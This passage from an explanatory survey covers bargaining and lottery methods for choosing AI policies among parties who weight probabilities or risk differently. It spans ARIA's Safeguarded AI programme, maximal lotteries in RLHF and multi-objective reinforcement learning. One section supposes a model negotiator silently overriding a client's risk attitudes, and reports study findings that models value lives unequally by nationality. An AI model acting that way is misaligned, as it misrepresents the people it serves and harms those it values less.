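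The British research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas. In the original plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed building "gatekeepers", AI systems that check other AI systems before and during use, and called for bargaining solutions to help train systems with several objectives. In a £3.4 million call for proposals, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA asked how to handle "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". A party's risk tolerance could mean the curve of its utility, its probability weights or the highest chance of harm it will accept. The earlier examples showed that curved utility and probability weights can move a bargain in opposite directions.

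In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced the end of the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*, moving £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and verification and making cybersecurity the first application. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The revised plan still calls for "quantitative bargaining solutions", including for cases where information about the stakeholders' attitudes to risk is incomplete, but it does not tie these solutions to expected utility or any other theory.

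ARIA also funded *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which applies social choice theory to collective consent. Social choice theory studies how to combine people's preferences into a group decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to every stage of AI development, starting with whether anyone should build the system. In a bargain, that first decision helps determine the disagreement point. If refusal means nobody gets a system, every party that wants one has a reason to compromise, but a party that could build its own can hold out for more.

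### Lotteries over a model's answers

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices and uses those predictions to score new answers, and training raises the language model's average score. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, object that this method can override a majority. In their example, two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Standard RLHF in effect favours the answer that wins the most comparisons. Red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so the model answers "red", although three of the five people like blue best.

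They propose replacing this method with a *maximal lottery*. For any two answers a and b, let M(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a minus the number who prefer b. A lottery π is maximal if, for every other lottery π′,

Σ π(a)·π′(b)·M(a, b) ≥ 0,

where the sum covers every pair of answers. Imagine drawing one answer from each lottery and holding a vote between the two. On average, the answer from the maximal lottery gets at least as many votes as the other. If one answer beats every other by a majority, as blue does in the example, the maximal lottery selects it for certain.

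Chance matters when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks three colours red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The maximal lottery gives each colour a one-third chance, and the model draws again each time someone asks. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, an existing family of training methods, approximates maximal lotteries. The name refers to Nash's theory of equilibrium in games, not to his bargaining solution.

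If 51 per cent of users prefer policy A and 49 per cent prefer policy B, a maximal lottery always selects A, whereas a bargain shares out the chances. With equal numbers on each side, as with the two towns, every pairwise vote among A, B and the compromise C is a tie, so every lottery over the three is maximal, including one that selects A for certain.

The formula is linear in probability, but it does not account for how people value a random answer. Suppose Ana, Bob and Carla each assign a utility of 1 to their favourite colour, 0.5 to their second choice and 0 to their last. White is also available, and each of them ranks it third and values it at 0.45. White loses every vote by two to one, so the maximal lottery gives it zero probability. If all three maximise expected utility, they value the lottery at 0.5 and prefer it to white. If they instead weight probabilities using the curve for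 gains that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, they value the lottery at only 0.42 and prefer white.

Parties who maximise expected utility may also reject the lottery. If the second choice were worth 0.9 and white 0.8, the lottery would be worth 0.63 and all three would again prefer white. Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend their rule because it respects majorities, handles cycles, limits the influence of irrelevant alternatives and needs only comparisons between pairs of answers. But such comparisons cannot show whether people would accept a random answer. Standard RLHF has a similar gap, because it averages scores over the model's possible answers and so assumes that value is linear in probability.

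*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists random choice alongside methods such as seeking consensus or helping the worst-off group, and notes that each expresses different moral priorities. It suggests that when the stakes are high, choosing a method may require public participation or institutional backing, not just good predictions of people's preferences.

### When the draw takes place and who sees it

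Suppose the two towns share an AI system that books hospital appointments, and residents of both towns often want the same slot. Policy A gives every disputed slot to town 1, and policy B gives them all to town 2. Policy C is a compromise schedule that each town values at 0.45, where 1 means winning every disputed slot. For towns with the 1992 curve, a single fair draw between A and B before deployment is worth 0.42 to each, so they prefer C, as with the hospital.

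The towns could instead draw separately for each disputed slot. Over 1,000 disputes, each town would usually win between 470 and 530. If a town cares only about its total share, the series of draws is worth about 0.496 to it, even with the 1992 curve. Both towns would then prefer the repeated draws to C, because each would be nearly certain to win about half the slots.

This argument assumes that the towns consider the series as a whole. If a town judges each dispute separately, it values each draw at only 0.42 of a slot, so the average over the series is also 0.42. People differ in this respect, as Baillon and colleagues found with bets on unknown odds. A developer who wants to know what repeated draws are worth to a party therefore has to ask about a long series as well as a single request.

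Holding a new draw for each request also lets users try again. In the example with three colours, someone who asks once has a one-in-three chance of getting their favourite, but someone who asks three times has about a 70 per cent chance of getting it at least once. Machina's mother could refuse Benjamin a second toss, but a chatbot user can ask again without permission. A developer could prevent this by drawing once for each user and question and reusing the result.

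Often nobody sees the draw. A language model typically samples its words at random, and the user reads only the finished answer. Even if the towns have agreed on fair odds, they cannot tell from a single result of a hidden draw whether those odds were used. Repetition helps here too. If the booking system were fair, one town or the other would win 550 or more of 1,000 disputes in fewer than one in 500 such series, so such a result would be good evidence of bias. A single draw before deployment leaves no such record, which makes public random numbers more important.

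A hidden draw may also be worth less to the loser, because people can hardly take comfort in a chance they didn't know they had. But Keren and Teigen's participants liked equal chances more than they liked tossing a coin, so a hidden draw might provoke fewer complaints. Fewer complaints would show only that the parties had not noticed the draw, not that they accepted it. If the parties can divide up the system's use, they could avoid a draw by taking turns or by giving each group of users its own policy.

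### Rare disasters

Repeated draws cannot average out a single irreversible disaster. Tversky and Kahneman used the same formula for losses as for gains, but fitted an exponent of 0.69 for losses. The table lists the weights this formula gives to small chances of a loss.

| Chance of disaster | Weight | Weight divided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.040 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0084 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 17 |
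| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00007 | 72 |

Suppose two parties are bargaining over a policy for an AI system that will run their shared power grid. A fast policy is worth 1 to each party, or −100 if there is a disaster. A cautious policy is worth 0.5, and having no system is worth 0. Party 1 maximises expected utility, and party 2 uses the 1992 curves for gains and losses.

| | Fast policy | Cautious policy |
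|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Value to party 1 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Value to party 2 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.16 |

If the parties have to choose one policy without a draw, the Nash solution is the cautious policy. If the arbitrator instead replaces party 2's weights with the stated probabilities, party 2's values become the same as party 1's, and the fast policy is better for both. The parties agree on the probabilities and on how bad a disaster would be, so the result depends only on how the arbitrator treats the weights.

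These weights are uncertain. The lowest probability in the 1992 experiment was 1 per cent, so the weight for 1 in 1,000 is an extrapolation. One of Prelec's proposed functions, exp(−(−ln p)^0.65), is close to the 1992 curves at moderate probabilities but gives a 1-in-1,000 chance a weight of 0.030, more than three times the 1992 weight for losses. With Prelec's weight for the 1-in-1,000 loss, party 2 would prefer no system to the fast policy. Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1979 that people either neglect or exaggerate very unlikely events, so some people may instead ignore such a small chance.

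How people learn about a risk also affects how much weight they give it. In 2004, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that people who learned the odds by sampling outcomes chose as if they *underweighted* rare events. Someone who has used an AI system a thousand times without trouble may therefore worry too little about a failure that would have alarmed them if they had read about it in a risk assessment.

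### Should the mechanism honour the weights?

The main argument for honouring the parties' weights is that the bargain needs their consent. If party 2 thinks the fast policy is worse than no system, it can refuse to sign, regardless of an arbitrator's corrected figures. Replacing its weights means assigning it preferences it doesn't have, and the other side may benefit from the change. In the power-grid example, a developer who profits from faster deployment would have an incentive to call party 2's caution a bias.

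Apparent overweighting can also be reasonable doubt about the stated odds. Suppose engineers put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, but a party thinks there is a 1.5 per cent chance that their world model is badly wrong, in which case a disaster is as likely as not. The party's overall probability of disaster is then

0.985 × 0.001 + 0.015 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0085,

almost exactly the weight that the 1992 curve gives to a 1-in-1,000 chance. An arbitrator who "corrected" this party would be discarding its judgement about the engineers. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a proof is only as reliable as its world model. In their example, the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, so a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.0001 and n is 1,000, that is only about 90 per cent.

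The strongest reason to correct the weights is that they can make a party's demands depend on how someone describes the risk. Suppose each request to an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Over 1,000 requests, the total chance is about 1 in 1,000, which has a weight of 0.0084. A party that weights each request separately and adds the weights gets 0.072, so it would demand almost nine times as much compensation for the same risk. Whoever wrote the question could therefore influence the bargain.

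Probability weighting can also misdirect safety spending. With the 1992 curve for losses, eliminating a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster reduces its weight by 0.0084. Cutting the chance of an equally bad disaster from 30 to 29 per cent reduces its weight by only 0.0067, although it prevents ten times as many disasters on average. Favouring the first reduction is hard to defend when officials bargain on behalf of the public, because the people who would suffer the extra disasters may not share the officials' weights.

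A party that especially fears large disasters can express this without weighting probabilities. ARIA's call for proposals suggests using societal risk curves, which show how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. Regulators use these curves to manage risks in nuclear power and aviation. If the parties agree that accidents with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer, their rule is stricter about large accidents than a limit on expected deaths would be. The added strictness is due to the size of the accidents, not their low probability.

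An arbitrator can separate some of these reasons before deciding what to correct by describing the same risk per request and per year, asking whether the party believes the stated odds, and asking how bad the disaster would be. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often revised inconsistent choices once they saw the conflict, so a party might reduce its own demands. If it still refuses the fast policy after seeing both descriptions, the case for honouring its refusal is stronger, at least when it is bargaining for itself.

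### Do language models obey expected utility?

People may also ask language models to negotiate for them or predict which lotteries they would accept. If a model follows expected utility and its client does not, it could correct the client's probability weights without telling anyone.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested the preferences of 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. The researchers repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, drawing on 500 descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot", and used the answers to fit a utility to each outcome. They then added lotteries to the comparisons and checked whether a lottery's utility matched the average utility of its outcomes. The gap shrank as models became more capable, as measured by MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

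The same trend appeared when the lottery was implicit. For example, a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election is a lottery over the candidates who might win. A model that follows expected utility should value the victory at the average of its utilities for those candidates, weighted by how likely it considers each one. Across models, the correlation between MMLU scores and the size of the gap between this average and the model's actual utility for the victory was about −0.68.

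These results suggest that more capable models come closer to expected utility, but the average gap could fail to show the errors that matter most for safety. If outcomes range from 0 to 1, overweighting a 1-in-1,000 chance as 0.0084 changes a lottery's value by less than 0.01. The error becomes decisive only when the unlikely outcome is a disaster whose harm far exceeds the benefits of the other outcomes, as in the power-grid example. A direct test would give models the common ratio and Allais problems, along with small chances of enormous losses. The models in the 2025 study are much weaker than those now in use, so the remaining gap may have changed.

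The researchers also asked the models which outcomes they themselves preferred, not which a client would prefer. Preferences can be consistent and still unacceptable. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. More capable models had more similar utilities, so two parties represented by such models might appear to agree more than they really do. When models could answer freely, even the largest ones gave the answer with the highest measured utility only a little more than 60 per cent of the time.

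A party choosing a model as its negotiator therefore needs a different test. The party could make a series of choices between lotteries, show the model some of them and ask it to predict the rest. If the model predicts choices that fit expected utility where the party made the common ratio choices, which violate it, the model is not representing the party's attitude to chance.

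## How is a bargain over AI policies computed when parties depart from expected utility?

An arbitrator can compare three hospital policies by hand, but an AI system can have far too many possible policies for that. If the towns' booking system settles 1,000 disputed appointments, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) ways to divide them between the towns. A computer has to find the best bargain without listing every option, and whether it can do so reliably depends on how the parties value lotteries.

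### The expected-utility case

A Markov decision process is a standard model of a system that acts repeatedly. At each step the system is in some state x and takes an action a. The state and action determine a reward for each party, rᵢ(x, a), and the probability P(x′ | x, a) that the next state is x′. For the booking system, the state could list the free slots and the waiting patients, and an action would give one of those patients a slot. A policy specifies the probability of each action in each state.

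Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, search over how often the system takes each action, not over policies directly. Let σₜ(x, a) be the probability that the system is in state x at step t and takes action a. These frequencies describe a possible policy if none is negative, the first step matches the known starting probabilities, and at every later step

Σₐ σₜ(x, a) = Σ σₜ₋₁(x′, a′)·P(x | x′, a′),

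where the second sum covers every previous state and action. The equation says that the system arrives in x only as often as its earlier actions lead there. Party i's expected total reward is then

Rᵢ = Σ σₜ(x, a)·rᵢ(x, a),

summed over all steps, states and actions.

Both the conditions and the totals are linear in the frequencies. The achievable combinations of expected totals therefore form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are policies that never randomise. To find the Nash solution, the computer maximises

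Σ log(Rᵢ − dᵢ),

which has the same solution as the product of gains. The logarithm is concave (its graph bends downwards), so this sum is concave in the frequencies and has no lesser peaks where an uphill search could get stuck. Dividing σₜ(x, a) by the total frequency of state x gives the probability with which the policy takes action a there.

The hospital decision has one step, one state and three actions, so the frequencies are the probabilities of choosing policies A, B and C. If the towns maximise expected utility, the programme returns the fair draw.

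Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the best action one state at a time, which fails here because the value of giving town 1 another slot depends on how many slots it gets elsewhere. At the solution, an extra unit of reward for party i has a weight proportional to 1/(Rᵢ − dᵢ), so a party with a small gain gets a large weight. *FairDICE* (2025) learns such weights from recorded data, adding one parameter per party. The right weights are not always enough to determine the policy. In the hospital example, A and B tie under equal weights, and the system still has to mix them. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) makes the general point that randomised policies are needed to reach the points between the corners of the set of achievable rewards, since policies without randomness reach only the corners.

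*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses the same polytope to choose an AI policy for people with different rewards, but applies voting methods instead of maximising Nash's product.

### Averaging before or after taking the product

Suppose a policy produces two equally likely runs, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the two parties. Averaging each party's payoffs first gives each an expected 0.5, and the product is 0.25. Taking the product within each run first gives 0 both times, so the average is 0.

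Diederik Roijers and colleagues distinguished these two orders in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014). Researchers call the first *scalarised expected return* and the second *expected scalarised return*. Later work, including a 2022 guide by Conor Hayes and colleagues, developed separate methods for each.

Only the first order gives Nash's solution. The second turns the group into an expected-utility maximiser of the kind Harsanyi described, which never prefers a draw to every one of its possible results. The hospital draw then scores 0 and the clinics score 0.2025, so the group chooses the clinics, although both towns would rather have the draw.

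Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless defend averaging last, because a policy can look fair on average and be unfair in every run. The survey's advice, which *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) quotes, is to average first when "the policy will be used many times and return accumulates across episodes". That condition fits the thousand appointments better than the one hospital. But even for the hospital, an arbitrator who averages last has to overrule the two towns even though they agree.

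The second order is also much harder to compute. Fan and colleagues show that any algorithm that solves it could also divide indivisible goods to maximise the geometric mean of people's utilities. No efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best division unless P = NP, an obstacle that averaging first avoids.

A system that averages last also needs to remember past rewards. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, one of n users receives a reward of 1 at random, and the system then chooses one user to leave out of a second round of rewards. If it remembers who won, it can leave that user out, and everyone ends up with 1. If it doesn't, it picks the right user with probability 1/n. Otherwise somebody ends up with nothing, which makes the geometric mean 0. The expected geometric mean is therefore 1/n instead of 1.

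*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the choice of policy depends on whether one averages the parties' totals before or after multiplying them. Mixing two one-sided policies gives a product of 25 if one averages first, but only 9 if one averages last. A compromise gives 16 either way. Totals of (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4) would produce these figures. In the paper's simulation of a taxi serving two groups of passengers, the policy chosen by averaging last served both groups in each episode. The policy chosen by averaging first usually served one group, chosen at random, for a whole episode.

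When a system makes several decisions, the arbitrator must also choose whether to judge each decision separately or all of them together. Hall and colleagues illustrate this with a task that two agents must do twice. Whoever does it alone bears a burden of 10, and if they share it, each bears 8. The table shows the burden on the worse-off agent.

| Plan | Each step, averaging first | Each step, averaging last | Whole run, averaging first | Whole run, averaging last |
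|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the task both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Agent 1, then agent 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin each time | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Toss once for who goes first | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Taking turns after a single toss does best in every column except the second. Two towns that dispute many appointments could take turns this way and largely avoid the choice between the two orders.

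### Risk aversion over a whole run

A party can maximise expected utility even if its utility is nonlinear in its total. If town 1's utility is the square root of the number of slots it wins, its expected utility depends on how that number varies between runs, which the frequencies alone do not determine.

Kim and colleagues solve this by adding each party's running total to the state. The reward for each step becomes the change in the utility of that total. With square-root utility, going from 4 slots to 9 earns a reward of 3 − 2 = 1. Over a run these rewards add up to the utility of the final total, so each party's expected utility is again linear in the frequencies, and the Nash programme stays concave whatever the shape of the utility curves.

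The amount of computation is a larger problem. If two parties can each have any whole-number total from 0 to 1,000, there are about a million combinations to track, and each further party multiplies that by about 1,000. The method does not contradict Fan and colleagues' result because the programme, though concave, can be enormous.

In a test on a simulated four-legged robot, Kim and colleagues rewarded movement in two perpendicular directions. They gave each direction a utility that rises ever faster with distance, as it would for a risk-loving party, and maximised the sum of the logarithms of the two expected utilities. The resulting policy picked one direction per run and varied it between runs. Its sum was 13.69, against 13.05 for the best of the other methods, so its product of expected utilities was about 1.9 times as large.

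### Which departures keep the search easy?

Suppose the parties draw once, before deployment, from a list of policies, and let qₖ be the chance of drawing policy k. Party i values the draw at Vᵢ(q). If every Vᵢ is concave in these chances, then the sum of log(Vᵢ − dᵢ) is also concave, and an uphill search finds the solution.

Maxmin expected utility passes this test. For each probability model P that the party considers possible, let L_P(q) be its expected utility from the draw. This is linear in q, and the party's value is the lowest L_P(q). For two draws q and r, and any λ between 0 and 1,

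V(λq + (1 − λ)r) = min over P of [λ·L_P(q) + (1 − λ)·L_P(r)] ≥ λ·V(q) + (1 − λ)·V(r).

The inequality holds because the left side uses the one model that is worst for the whole mixture, while the right side uses the worst model for each policy separately. For example, suppose policy F is worth 1 under one model and 0.2 under another, and policy G is the reverse. Each policy is worth 0.2 to the party, but a fair draw between them is worth 0.6 under either model.

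This assumes that the party thinks the draw removes the ambiguity. If it takes the worst case for each policy separately, as Saito allows, the fair draw is worth only 0.2. The value of a draw is then linear in q, and a weighted average of a linear and a concave function is still concave. The search therefore stays easy whichever view the party takes of the draw, but the arbitrator has to know that view to get the right answer.

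The method is less reliable for a full Markov decision process if the models differ in how the system's surroundings respond. The same policy then produces different frequencies under different models, and the requirement that all these frequencies come from one policy is not linear.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that financial regulators and engineers use, has the opposite shape. It is the average of the worst share α of outcomes. Hall and colleagues mention it as an open challenge for their approach. One can write it as

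V(q) = max over c of [c − E(shortfall below c)/α],

where the best c is the outcome at the edge of the worst share. For a fixed c, the bracket is linear in q. Call it M_c(q). Then

V(λq + (1 − λ)r) = max over c of [λ·M_c(q) + (1 − λ)·M_c(r)] ≤ λ·V(q) + (1 − λ)·V(r),

because choosing c separately for each draw can only raise the total. CVaR is therefore convex in the mixing probabilities, and a party that uses it is averse to mixing. It is concave in payments, though, so averaging two contracts state by state does not hurt such a party. Results that call CVaR easy to optimise usually concern payments.

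The search can fail in the hospital example. Suppose each town values a lottery at the average of its worst 80 per cent of outcomes. In a fair draw between A and B, these consist of a 50 per cent chance of nothing and a 30 per cent chance of the hospital, so the draw is worth 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The clinics are worth 0.45. But as probability shifts from the fair draw to the clinics, in equal amounts from A and B, both towns' values fall at first. They reach a minimum of about 0.34 when the clinics have a 60 per cent chance, and return to 0.375 only when that chance reaches 73 per cent. A search that starts at the fair draw and takes small steps therefore stops there, although both towns prefer the clinics.

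| How the parties value a draw | Shape in the mixing probabilities | Is an uphill search reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Linear | Yes |
| Maxmin expected utility | Concave | Yes |
| Weighting function √p | Concave | Yes |
| Gul's disappointment aversion | Varies, but each target value is a linear condition | Not directly |
| Weighting function p², or CVaR | Convex | Not in general |
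| The 1992 weighting curve | Neither | Not in general |

The sum of logarithms can be concave even when values are convex. With w(p) = p², it is concave if A and B are the only policies, but not once the clinics are added.

Gul's theory allows another method. A lottery is worth at least v to a party exactly when its average score at v is zero or more, and the average score is linear in the probabilities. A linear programme can therefore check whether any lottery gives both parties at least a given pair of target values. With two parties, the computer can step through party 1's possible values and find the highest value party 2 can get with each. The number of combinations of target values grows quickly with the number of parties.

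*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for a single party that follows prospect theory and whose reward depends on the final state. The achievable probabilities of the final outcomes still form a polytope, but the party's value is neither concave nor convex over it. The algorithm approximates the best value to any chosen precision, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Evaluating one fixed policy takes only polynomial time. The best policy may have to randomise even with one party, when fairness between parties is not a concern.

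In one example, a person finds a betting coupon and can choose between two bets. The safer bet gives a 95 per cent chance of €20. The riskier one costs €5 and has a higher average payoff, €23.30 against €19, but a 44 per cent chance of losing the €5. With standard parameters, prospect theory values the safer bet at 11.07 and the riskier one at 10.19. If the person finds two coupons, the theory recommends one bet of each kind, but applying it to each coupon separately would lead to the safer bet twice. Someone who maximises the average payoff would take the riskier bet twice.

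### Searching a short list

If the parties have narrowed the options to a few policies, a computer can try every lottery on a fine grid. With three policies and steps of one percentage point, there are 5,151 lotteries. For each one, the computer calculates every party's value and multiplies the values together, so the method works whatever the shape of the weighting functions. It can then search more finely around the best few lotteries.

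The 1992 curve needs extra grid points near 0 and 100 per cent, where it is steepest. It gives a 1 per cent chance a weight of about 0.06, so a one-percentage-point grid could miss a useful draw. Checking only the definite policies could also miss the solution, which can be a draw even for parties who dislike mixing.

The number of policies limits this method more than the number of parties does. With ten policies, one-point steps produce about 4 trillion draws and ten-point steps produce 92,378. The ten-point steps are enough to find promising regions but not to prove that one of them contains the best draw.

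### Lotteries over divisible resources

Parties may also bargain over shares of a resource, such as the computing capacity that runs an AI system. Phade and Anantharam (2018), in *Optimal Resource Allocation over Networks via Lottery-Based Mechanisms*, study this problem for people who follow prospect theory. Their method maximises the sum of the parties' values, not Nash's product, and covers only gains.

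In their example, ten people share 10 units of capacity. Each values x units at x^0.88 and weights probabilities by the 1992 curve. An equal division gives everyone 1 unit, for a total value of 10. A lottery that gives one person 9.79 units and divides the rest among the other nine raises the total to 14.17, because each person has a 10 per cent chance of winning but weights it at 0.19. Since the parties are alike, the lottery raises each one's value from 1 to about 1.42, which also raises the Nash product.

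The same curve made a fair draw unattractive to two towns, because they underweight an even chance. If ten towns competed for one hospital, each would value a fair draw at 0.19 instead of 0.10. The curve can therefore make a lottery more or less attractive depending on how many parties share it. The gain exists only before the draw, after which nine of the ten people have 0.024 units each.

To find the best lottery, Phade and Anantharam treat it as a list of equally likely results and vary the amounts instead of the chances. The weight on an amount depends on its rank among the amounts the person might get. Once the arbitrator has fixed everyone's ranking of the results, the weights are constants, and the problem is concave if each person's value function for capacity is concave. Phade and Anantharam prove that prices can then guide the parties to the best amounts. Under the same conditions,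 the problem would also be concave if the objective were Nash's sum of logarithms.

Choosing the rankings is the hard part. When two people share one link, one person's larger amount should coincide with the other's smaller amount. But if capacity is cheaper in one outcome, both will want their larger amount there. Phade and Anantharam prove that finding the best rankings is NP-hard, even with two equally likely outcomes, because any method for finding them could also be used to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums.

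The difficulty disappears if the capacity limit only has to hold on average, for instance if the operator can rent extra machines when it needs them. The maximum in this easier problem is an upper bound on the maximum in the original one. In an example with two people, the bound is 8.28 and the true maximum is 7.56. For weighting curves of the usual shape, the solution gives each person a low amount most of the time and an occasional bonus.

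### What the arbitrator has to ask, and how errors matter

Every method above needs a disagreement value for each party, which is easy to leave out. *[Re] FairDICE* (2026) defines Nash welfare as the sum of the logarithms of expected returns, and *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) multiplies expected rewards. Neither formula subtracts a disagreement value, which amounts to setting it at 0. Suppose that town 1 would have a facility worth 0.2 if the talks failed. Under expected utility, the Nash solution then gives the town a 60 per cent chance of the hospital instead of 50.

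The arbitrator also needs each party's utility for the definite outcomes. The scale of these utilities does not matter. Fan and colleagues showed this in a game where a system collects gold, gems and swords. When they raised the reward for swords to 50, a system that maximised a weighted sum began to ignore the gems, while one that maximised Nash welfare collected much the same mix as before.

Hall and colleagues prove that raising everyone's gains to the same power also leaves the ranking of definite outcomes unchanged, but it can change the ranking when the parties can use draws. If the arbitrator records the square roots of the towns' true utilities, the hospital still counts as 1 and nothing as 0, but the clinics rise from 0.45 to 0.67. The clinics then appear better than the fair draw, although the towns prefer the draw if they maximise expected utility.

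Weighting functions are harder to measure. Brihaye and colleagues point out that the standard parameters come from the behaviour of many people and only approximate those of any one person. The table shows what each town loses if the arbitrator assumes the wrong function and so picks the wrong option. The arbitrator picks the fair draw if they assume expected utility and the clinics if they assume the 1992 curve.

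| True weighting function | Value of the fair draw | Loss from assuming expected utility | Loss from assuming the 1992 curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| √p | 0.71 | 0 | 0.26 |
| p (expected utility) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1992 formula, γ = 0.69 | 0.454 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 1992 formula, γ = 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0 |
| p² | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |

The choice switches when γ is about 0.68. Near that point, a small error changes what the towns build but leaves them only slightly worse off by their own valuations. Large errors in either direction leave them significantly worse off, so neither assumption is a safe default.

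When the towns are alike, the arbitrator can avoid most of this by asking each whether it prefers the clinics or the fair draw. That does not work if they disagree. Suppose town 2 maximises expected utility and town 1 has w(p) = p^k. The best draw between A and B gives town 1 a chance of k/(k + 1), and the Nash solution switches from this draw to the clinics when k reaches about 1.34. At that point town 1 prefers the draw (0.47 to 0.45) and town 2 prefers the clinics (0.45 to 0.43). The outcome then depends on how the arbitrator measures town 1's weight for an even chance. At a weight of 0.41, the solution is a draw that gives town 1 a 56 per cent chance of the hospital, but at 0.38 both towns get clinics.
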